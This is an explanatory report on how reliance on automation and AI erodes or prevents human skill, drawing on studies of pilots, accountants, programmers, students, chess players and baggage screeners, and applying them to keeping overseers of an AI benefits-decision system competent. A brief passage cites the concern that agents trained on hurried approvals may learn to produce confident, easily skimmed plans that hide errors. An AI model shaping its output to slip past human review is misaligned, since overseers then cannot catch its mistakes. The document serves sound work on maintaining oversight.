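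Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing and check it as they go. That would be encouraging for overseers, whose work is mostly following and checking. But the link could have another explanation, such as conscientious pilots both daydreaming less and studying more. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

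Bainbridge worried that operators would lose both manual skills and knowledge. This evidence suggests that manual skills last better. Almost everything a caseworker does relies on skills that fade quickly, such as remembering the steps for an unusual claim, keeping track of missing evidence, or noticing that a figure can't be right. The office's staff also lose far more practice than the Polish endoscopists did, since they now decide only the rare claims.

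### Accountants who lost their software

A case from accounting comes closer to that amount of disuse. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied an IT service firm that used software to automate accounting for fixed assets, the buildings and equipment that a business keeps for years and writes down in value over time. The software seemed to work well, but managers decided to stop using it. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, which interviewed Rinta-Kahila, the accountants then could not do the task without it, which caused serious problems for clients.

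*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the case, describes how both the workers and the organisation grew complacent as they relied more on the software. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully, so their skills eroded. Workers and managers may not realise this is happening. Clients still got their reports because the software was doing the work, so the results would not have shown that the accountants were losing the ability to produce them.

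The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Overseers who no longer know the rules will disagree with the system less often, and their managers may conclude that the system has improved.

The accounting case shows how serious the loss of skill can be, but not how common it is or how quickly it happens, because it concerns one firm and the researchers could study the loss only after the managers had withdrawn the software. The software was also conventional automation rather than an AI system that learns from data, though that difference probably matters little for someone who has stopped doing the calculations. Some of the accountants may not have lost a skill, since those who joined after the software arrived might never have done the work by hand. Their failure would have looked the same to the client.

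## Do novices who work with AI acquire the skill at all?

A recruit who joins the benefits office after its system arrives has no earlier skill to lose, but may never acquire the skill at all, a risk called never-skilling. The office's ordinary records won't show whether this has happened. A recruit who accepts every decision the system makes will be right on 97.7% of claims both in the first week and a year later, whether or not they have learned anything. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston as saying that people who work this way are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

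Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, a lasting change in what they can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on everyday AI use cover many people but show only performance, and that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale.

Measuring learning therefore takes the same unaided tests and comparison group as measuring deskilling. But novices start low and usually improve, so a gain can hide the harm. Suppose two recruits each get 50% of rare claims right when they arrive. After a year, the one who worked with the system gets 60% right unaided, and the one who decided claims alone gets 75%. We need the comparison to see that the first recruit, who gained 10 points, might have gained 25 by working alone.

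### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran this kind of experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct version when asked. Everyone then took a quiz without the AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

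The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below roughly three quarters of those who coded by hand. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

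The AI users learned something about Trio, but less than the engineers who worked without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Anthropic suggests that this is how they learned to debug. This gap is worrying because overseers also have to notice when a plausible result is wrong and work out why.

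The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or fix the errors in their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
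| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers who had no AI. Having an AI available therefore didn't prevent learning. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well anyway. The groups are also very small, and the highest average comes from only two people.

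The engineers who handed the debugging over to the AI scored lowest and were also the slowest. Similarly, a recruit in the benefits office who drafts decisions and lets the AI system check them may not learn to check decisions, which is the skill an overseer needs most.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and about half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the assistant the correct solutions in advance, so participants could get an accurate answer just by asking for it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty,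 so the researchers treated skipping a question as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | Sample | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The drops in questions solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people before the AI was available. The effect on solving shrank by more than half, and the difference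 in skipping could have been due to chance.

Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, and that assumes people would have solved every extra question they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation.

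These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiments show the effect of missing 15 minutes of practice, not whether people can acquire a new skill. But a recruit who gives up sooner on a difficult file will also learn less from it.

In the repeat experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the questions alone. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the group without AI. Participants who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, although both had practised unaided. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though a short pretest found no significant difference. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the rest in the same way, so asking for hints may not explain their higher score.

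### A plain chatbot and a restricted one

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of help matters by assigning different kinds to nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost, the students came from about fifty maths classes at one Turkish school, which gave four 90-minute sessions to the experiment. In each session, students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without any help.

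One group practised with only notes and a textbook. Another had a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a restricted version, which used advice from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints instead of answers.

The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the restricted one raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The restricted version largely removed this harm. If students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 on both the practice problems and the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and the restricted chatbot group 91 and roughly 40. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought that both chatbots worked well.

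This is the strongest of the three experiments for judging how to design AI help, because the researchers assigned the two chatbots and tested real schoolwork. It can't show that hints caused the difference between the chatbots' results, since the restricted chatbot also had the teachers' advice. The safeguards prevented a loss, but students whose practice grades more than doubled were still no better at mathematics than students with a textbook.

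### When people learn more with a machine

Other students have learned more from an AI tutor than from a good teacher. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. The classes were better than lectures because students worked on problems together and the instructor gave feedback. Each student learned one topic in class and another with the tutor, so the researchers could compare the same students under both conditions.

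Physics students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, and in less time. After adjusting for other differences, the advantage was 0.63 standard deviations, according to *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a blog post by an economics teacher who built his own tutor. The published version of the study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

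Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor took students through the same activities as the class and included the feedback Kestin planned to give there. KQED reports that it was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result doesn't contradict the Turkish one, because Kestin and colleagues compared the tutor with a class, where students can't work at their own pace, rather than with students practising alone.

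Trials of AI tutors for simulated surgery had less impressive results, but in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review that combines several of them, found no difference between AI and expert tutors on one measure of skill. On another, trainees with the AI did slightly better, but most of the weight came from a single trial with serious flaws. The AI tutors also seem to have distracted trainees more. An AI tutor that only matched an expert would still be useful to an organisation whose experts have little time to teach.

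Chess offers a much longer test. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to compare more than 20,000 tournament players. Access to the machines raised Western players' ratings by about 11 points on the Elo scale, which runs from around 800 for a novice to nearly 2,900 for a world champion. The advantage disappeared once Soviet players could get the machines too.

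A gain of eleven points is small, raising a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. But the researchers knew only who could have bought a chess computer, not who trained with one, so the people who did probably gained more than eleven points. Two details support the idea that the machines caused the improvement. Players improved more with the white pieces, and early models were better practice for playing white. The gain was also confined to players weaker than the best machines on sale at the time.

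Players faced their tournament opponents without a computer, so their results measure what they could do alone. In these games, players with access to chess computers became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders, because a machine doesn't get tired and make the careless mistakes that people make. Similarly, a trainee who practises only on the AI system's errors might get no better at spotting a mistake by a claimant or a colleague.

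### Who does the work

The designs differ mainly in whether learners could finish a problem without trying to solve it:

| Design | Could learners skip the attempt? | What the machine provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Yes | Code or explanations on request | Worse than no AI |
| Assistant for fractions and reading | Yes | Answers or hints on request | Worse than no AI |
| Plain maths chatbot | Yes | Answers on request | Worse than no AI |
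| Restricted maths chatbot | Not easily | Hints | About the same as no AI |
| Physics tutor | Not easily | Feedback, with the answer after an attempt | Better than a class |
| Chess computer | No | A reply to each move | Better than no access |

Liu's fraction experiments come closest to showing that it matters whether learners try a problem before seeing its solution. In both groups, anyone who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution. People without AI could see a solution only after an attempt, while people with AI could also get one beforehand, and the AI group did worse later. That group may also have done worse because they lost a tool they had got used to. In the repeat, Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the other group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removing it when the AI group lost the AI.

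Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this result. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, they argue that people build a skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished work can't replace this. If they are right, a learner who has an AI make the attempts ends up with good work but no more ability than before.

People can learn from complete solutions, so the argument is too strong in that form. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions to maths problems, written by ChatGPT, produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with less than 2% for people who got no help. The two engineers who had the AI write their code and then asked it questions also did well. A solution seems to help learners if they study it, but to harm their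 learning if they just use it to move on to the next problem.

Beginners may need to see solutions at first. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a learner with no framework for a problem becomes redundant or disruptive once they have one. A recruit who has never heard of the rule on foreign earnings can only guess at the first few claims that involve it. An office could explain two or three such claims in full and then require the recruit to attempt the rest.

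Novices can attempt a task themselves and still learn little from it. The engineers who had the AI debug their code learned the least, even though they had code of their own to work on. When something went wrong, they turned to the AI, while the engineers without AI had to think the problem through. Feedback after an attempt probably teaches more if the learner first has to look for the mistake.

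Evidence from across the field doesn't yet confirm that these design details matter. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined studies of university students and found that neither task type, AI tool nor course length explained why results differed. But those categories are broad, and none of them covers whether students had to try a problem before getting help.

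### What this means for prediction training

Prediction training requires trainees to commit to a prediction before they see the system's decision. In this respect, it resembles the physics tutor and the chess computer more than the plain chatbot, which is a reason to hope that trainees would learn from it.

But the successful learners attempted the same kind of problem they later had to solve. The physics students solved physics problems, the chess players played chess, and Kawakami's novices decided child-maltreatment cases. Predicting decisions is a different task from making them, and even a small difference between practice and the real task can leave a gap in skill, as it did in chess. The version of the exercise in which trainees decide the claim before predicting the system's answer is therefore much closer to the designs that worked.

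The feedback also has to be correct. The physics tutor had correct solutions, but trainees who see only the system's decisions could learn its errors, even though they answer before seeing each decision.

A trainee can also predict without thinking, for example by answering "approve" every time. The office can make this harder by asking which facts led to the prediction. When a prediction is wrong, the office could have the trainee look in the file for the reason before seeing an expert's explanation. The trainee would then do the part of the work that the least successful engineers left to the AI.

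No experiment has tested whether prediction training teaches novices to decide cases well, and none of the experiments on learning changed only whether learners tried a problem before or after seeing the answer. The restricted chatbot also used advice from teachers, and the physics tutor also let students work at their own pace, so the case for prediction training rests on its resemblance to designs that worked partly for other reasons.

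### From a quarter of an hour to a career

Most of these experiments were very short. Liu's participants finished in about 15 minutes, and the engineers took their quiz straight after the coding task. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they grow with daily use. Small losses from each session could add up over a year, or novices could make them up the next time they work alone.

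One trial followed students into their next course. At Foshan University in China, 386 students took an eight-week animal physiology laboratory course, about half of them with AI help under a teacher's supervision. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* reports that the AI group scored 94.3 on the final exam, compared with 89.1 for the other students. In the following course, the scores were 85.9 and 84.3, a difference that could be due to chance. An advantage at the end of training can evidently shrink, and a disadvantage may shrink too.

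*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. This suggests that the harm isn't limited to shorter experiments, but students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over those years may have contributed to the decline.

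The participants also differ from new office employees. Most were students or people recruited online, and those in Liu's study were paid the same however many questions they got right. New employees have more reason to learn, because they will need the skill for years, but also more reason to let the AI do the work, because a manager is waiting for the result.

Nobody has followed trainees who learned with AI until they became experts. Researchers could track the chess players for longest, but most were already strong when the data on them began. Even the less experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced.

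This makes it hard to decide when novices should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests hospitals should perhaps restrict access to AI for trainees who don't yet have basic clinical competence. That is a sensible precaution, but no experiment shows how much unaided practice would be enough. If it takes three years to become an expert caseworker, the eight-week physiology course is about 5% as long.

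## What keeps overseers able to judge for themselves, and how can it be tested?

An overseer who has learned to decide claims can still lose that skill while checking a system that is nearly always right. Airlines and airports faced this problem long before benefits offices did, and they have tried most of the countermeasures that people now propose for AI: scheduled work without automation, known errors planted in the queue, rotation between tasks, and periodic requalification.

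### Deciding some cases without the AI

The most direct countermeasure is to have overseers keep doing the work themselves, as aviation regulators advise pilots to do. A bulletin from the European regulator EASA, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises American airlines to have pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and practise with different parts of the automation switched off. It leaves the timing to the captain, who should consider weather, traffic and the state of the crew. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, which suggests that nobody yet knew how much practice was enough.

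Both documents are recommendations, and the FAA later drew up a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to find out what airlines had done about its advice. Pilots may not be practising much. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flying took up less than five minutes of the average flight at three large airlines. It also mentions that pilots fear punishment because flight recorders show every deviation. It recommends that airlines tolerate less precise flying while pilots practise. A benefits office that counted unaided decisions in appraisals would give its staff a similar reason to avoid difficult claims.

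There is some evidence that regular practice helps. A RASG-PA advisory describes an experiment in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Among long-haul pilots with at least 2,000 or 3,000 flying hours, recent practice seemed to matter more than total hours. The pilots weren't assigned to their routes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The advisory also cites a thesis by Puentes, which reports that pilots returning from a break regained up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes.

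Five minutes is probably far too optimistic for casework, because the mental skills that Casner and colleagues studied fade faster than hand-eye skills. The Polish endoscopists are another reason for caution, because regular work without AI did not prevent the fall in their detection rate, if that fall was real. Lack of feedback may be one reason, since an endoscopist who misses a growth seldom finds out.

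The benefits office can give feedback by showing the system's answer after each unaided decision and having an expert settle any disagreement before the letter goes out.

Suppose ten overseers each check 10,000 claims a year, and that checking a claim takes ten minutes while deciding one from scratch takes 40. Deciding five claims a week unaided will take each overseer an extra two and a half hours, or about 6% of a 40-hour week. Over 46 working weeks, each overseer will decide 230 claims this way. Only about two of them will be rare if the office picks them at random, compared with 46 if it includes one rare claim every week. Each unaided decision also gives the office an independent check on the system.

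### Planting known errors

Unaided practice shows whether overseers can decide a claim, but not whether they notice a wrong decision during routine work. Airports test whether baggage screeners notice threats during routine work with a method called threat image projection. A computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. The fakes also keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop reporting them.

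Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. On average, screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. The scores reflect some real ability, since a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which works out at a detection rate of about 85%.

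Scores on the fake threats also overstate how well screeners detect real items, because screeners detected more of the fakes. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Average scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have been getting used to the pictures, and the airport had no comparison group that worked without fake threats. The study is therefore better evidence that planted errors measure vigilance than that they maintain it.

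A test also needs many planted errors to distinguish one person's performance from another's. A test's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7, or 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. In the first half-year, the airport needed 93 fake threats per screener to reach 0.7 and 159 to reach 0.8. By the last half-year, it needed 189 and 324, because most screeners were scoring near the top and differed less. By then, 82% of screeners had seen too few fakes for a reliability of 0.8. Yet screeners who score below a threshold often have to retrain and requalify, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

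A standard formula gives the reliability of a longer or shorter test:

new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of items divided by the old number. With 50 fake threats instead of 93, k is about 0.54 and the reliability drops from 0.7 to 0.56. On the last half-year's figures, 50 fake threats would give a reliability of only 0.38. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had already recommended pooling scores over time and using a large, representative library of threats in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

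The benefits office could build its library from closed claims on which the system's decision proved wrong. It would change the names, return the files to the queue with the original decision attached, and make sure that approving one of them could not send a letter. Somebody has already caught these errors, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has caught, and the score would overstate how well overseers detect errors, as at the airport.

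Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the computer reports that it contains no fake threat. An overseer who flags a claim and immediately learns that it isn't a planted error could likewise assume the claim is correct. To reduce this risk, the office could wait until the end of the week to reveal which errors it planted.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose planting errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the overseer. The three also suggest signals that take less effort to collect, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or an overseer who disagrees with the system less often over time. But these signals may only mean that the system has improved. Planted errors can show whether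 the overseer is still catching mistakes, because they are known to be wrong. All such monitoring is also surveillance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that employers may use the data for other purposes, and that overseers may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

### Rotation and requalification

Rotation can protect attention or skill, but the two need very different schedules. Schedules that protect attention are measured in minutes. The Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners' detection of fake threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time. But according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes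 over time, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical.

Switching tasks every 20 minutes gives overseers a rest, but it won't keep their knowledge of the entitlement rules fresh unless the other task uses those rules. To keep that knowledge fresh, the office could periodically move each overseer to a desk where people decide claims from the beginning. If all ten spent four weeks a year there, the office would lose 40 weeks of checking, nearly a year's work for one full-time overseer, but the claims they decided would partly make up for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but no known trial has tested whether this prevents the loss of skill caused by working with AI.

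Requalification requires overseers to pass a test periodically to keep their role. The test doesn't maintain skill by itself, though people may study for it. It is mainly useful for finding those who need more practice. In the 1971 experiment, pilots' skills declined after four months without practice, so an annual test could come too late for someone who has stopped deciding claims altogether.

Any pass mark will give the wrong result for some people. If overseers must catch at least 35 of 50 planted errors, someone who catches 80% of errors on average will fail about 3% of the time, and someone who catches only 60% will pass about 10% of the time. Testing anyone near the mark on 50 more errors would be better than retraining a competent overseer or leaving a poor one in place.

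### Three scores for each overseer

What should the test contain? The office could measure three abilities on different sets of claims, so that nobody can answer one part from memory of another:

1. For unaided accuracy, the overseer decides claims with the system's decision hidden, and the office compares the answers with verified outcomes.
2. For prediction, the overseer states what the system decided on past claims. The office scores this separately on claims the system got wrong.
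3. For the catch rate, the overseer works through an ordinary queue containing planted errors. The office also records wrong overrides, meaning the share of the system's correct decisions that the overseer overturns.

The prediction test needs separate scores for the system's correct decisions and its errors, because someone who always predicts that the system will decide correctly will be right 97.7% of the time and foresee none of the errors.

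A high prediction score on the system's errors, combined with a low catch rate, is a warning sign. Suppose an overseer correctly predicts the system's decision on 270 of its 300 wrong decisions on rare claims, but catches only 90 when working through a queue of similar claims. Even if the overseer had foreseen all 90 of those, that would leave 180 errors that they could foresee and would still accept. In general,

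share foreseen but accepted ≥ share foreseen − catch rate

which here is 90% − 30%, or at least 60% of the errors. This overseer knows how the system behaves and isn't using that knowledge to correct it. They may believe that the wrong decisions are right, or they may know better and not be checking. The unaided test helps to distinguish these explanations, as in these invented results for rare claims:

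| Unaided accuracy | Errors foreseen | Catch rate | Wrong overrides | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 80% | 2% | Knows both the rules and the system |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 1% | Can decide the claims but follows the system or isn't paying attention |
| 65% | 90% | 30% | 1% | Has learned the system's decisions in place of the rules |
| 90% | 40% | 85% | 10% | Knows the rules but overrules the system at almost every disagreement |

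The remedy depends on the result. The inattentive overseer needs shorter sessions, more planted errors or fewer claims to check. The overseer with 65% unaided accuracy needs to decide claims and then see the verified answers, and more prediction practice could make things worse. The overseer who overrules the system too often is the best candidate for prediction training, because they don't know where the system can be trusted.

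The office should report the rate of wrong overrides alongside the catch rate because correct decisions vastly outnumber errors. The airport study has no equivalent figure because its system didn't properly record false alarms. Buser and colleagues note that airports can measure false alarms by also showing complete images of harmless bags. The office can similarly plant claims whose decisions are verified as correct.

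The number of planted errors determines how precise the catch rate is. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

where c is the measured catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. For an overseer who catches 40 of 50, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. That is enough to identify someone who catches 30%, but not to rank two colleagues who score 80% and 70%.

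With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points. Planting that many for each of the ten overseers would add 2,000 files a year to the office's work, which would take about a fifth of one overseer's time. It would also raise the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 2.3% to 4.2%, which might make overseers more inclined to report errors and so inflate the measured catch rate.

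No known study has given overseers all three tests. The closest evidence comes from studies of each ability separately, so the explanations in the table are still hypotheses. An office would have to check them, for example by seeing whether the suggested remedy works.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise it, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what the system does. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias can still catch only 30% of them.

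These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

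The dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate provisions apply to systems meant for public authorities.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but Parliament and the member states kept a softer version. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that, in practice, organisations should document their training but don't have to certify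 each person's competence. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent, trained overseers remains.

An office could therefore comply with Article 4 by running a course that leaves nobody better at catching errors. Article 26 requires more, but lets the office decide what counts as competent. The EU's rules for airport screeners are much more specific. They limit how long screeners can look at X-ray images and require extra training for those whose scores on fake threats are too low. The EU could regulate AI oversight similarly, but somebody would first have to develop tests with planted errors that predict how well people catch real ones.

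### What hospitals and professional bodies have adopted

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that by late 2026 hospitals had begun introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. This can keep unsuitable tools away from novices, but a hospital would still have to test trainees to know whether they could work without the approved tools.

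Others have focused on teaching people about the AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians* describes how Premier Health teaches its physicians how the algorithms they use learn and when they might fail. This might help physicians anticipate errors, but in Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who noticed that the AI made mistakes often adopted those mistakes anyway.

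The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society have published a framework of physicians' responsibilities, which include exercising clinical judgement, overseeing the safe use of AI and preparing the next generation. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes the framework's statement that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". The duties are broad, and the framework doesn't set a schedule of unaided practice or a pass mark. It also leaves hospitals to work out which tasks physicians can safely stop practising.

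### Which skills can people let go?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the current design of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes many steps, faster than a person can review them, and keeps asking for approval. The person gets tired and starts approving without looking closely, and their skill declines because they do less of the underlying work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes later errors harder to catch.

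Observation supports some of this. Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers who oversee agents sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. But the developers also set limits on the agent in advance and planned the work with it, so they did more than approve its output. Nobody has demonstrated the whole cycle, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports no experiment of its own.

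The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it.

Losing a skill may matter less if technology reduces the need for it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because they can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out patients who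 had complications before the technology caught up. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) agrees that deskilling isn't always bad, but argues that surgeons still need a fallback if a robot fails mid-operation, and that not every hospital can afford the robots.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people need skills both to take over when a machine fails and to notice when it has made a mistake. Chehade is talking about taking over. A surgeon using a robot still performs the operation and can often see bleeding, even without knowing how to do the open version. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are mainly concerned with mistakes that nobody will notice unless the overseer understands the work.

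Letting a skill lapse is reasonably safe if failures are obvious, something else can deal with them in time, and nobody needs the skill to judge whether the machine is right. The backup must also be available where the work happens, so a surgeon who may move to a hospital without a robot has more reason to learn open surgery. The warning about degraded oversight applies when errors look like ordinary output, the overseer is the last check, and checking the work uses the same knowledge as doing it.

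In the benefits office, these conditions separate skills that might seem equally old-fashioned:

| Skill | Could an overseer check decisions without it? | What else could do the job? | Keep practising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up payments by hand | Yes | A calculator or a second program | No |
| Finding a form in the paper archive | Usually | A few archive staff | Only those staff |
| Deciding which foreign earnings count | No | Another expert, if someone spots the problem | Yes |
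| Noticing that a document is missing | No | An automatic check, for documents on a fixed list | Yes |

The system's failures are rarely urgent here. If it stopped working for a week, about 2,000 claims would pile up, but most could wait. The office's main reason to preserve skill is therefore to catch wrong decisions while the system appears to be working normally.

The office can test its guesses about which skills matter by randomly assigning half its overseers to stop practising one skill for six months while the others continue. Both groups' queues would include planted errors that the skill should help them catch. If the two groups catch similar numbers, the practice time is probably better spent on something else. With five overseers in each group, the office could detect only a large difference, so several offices would need to run the test together.
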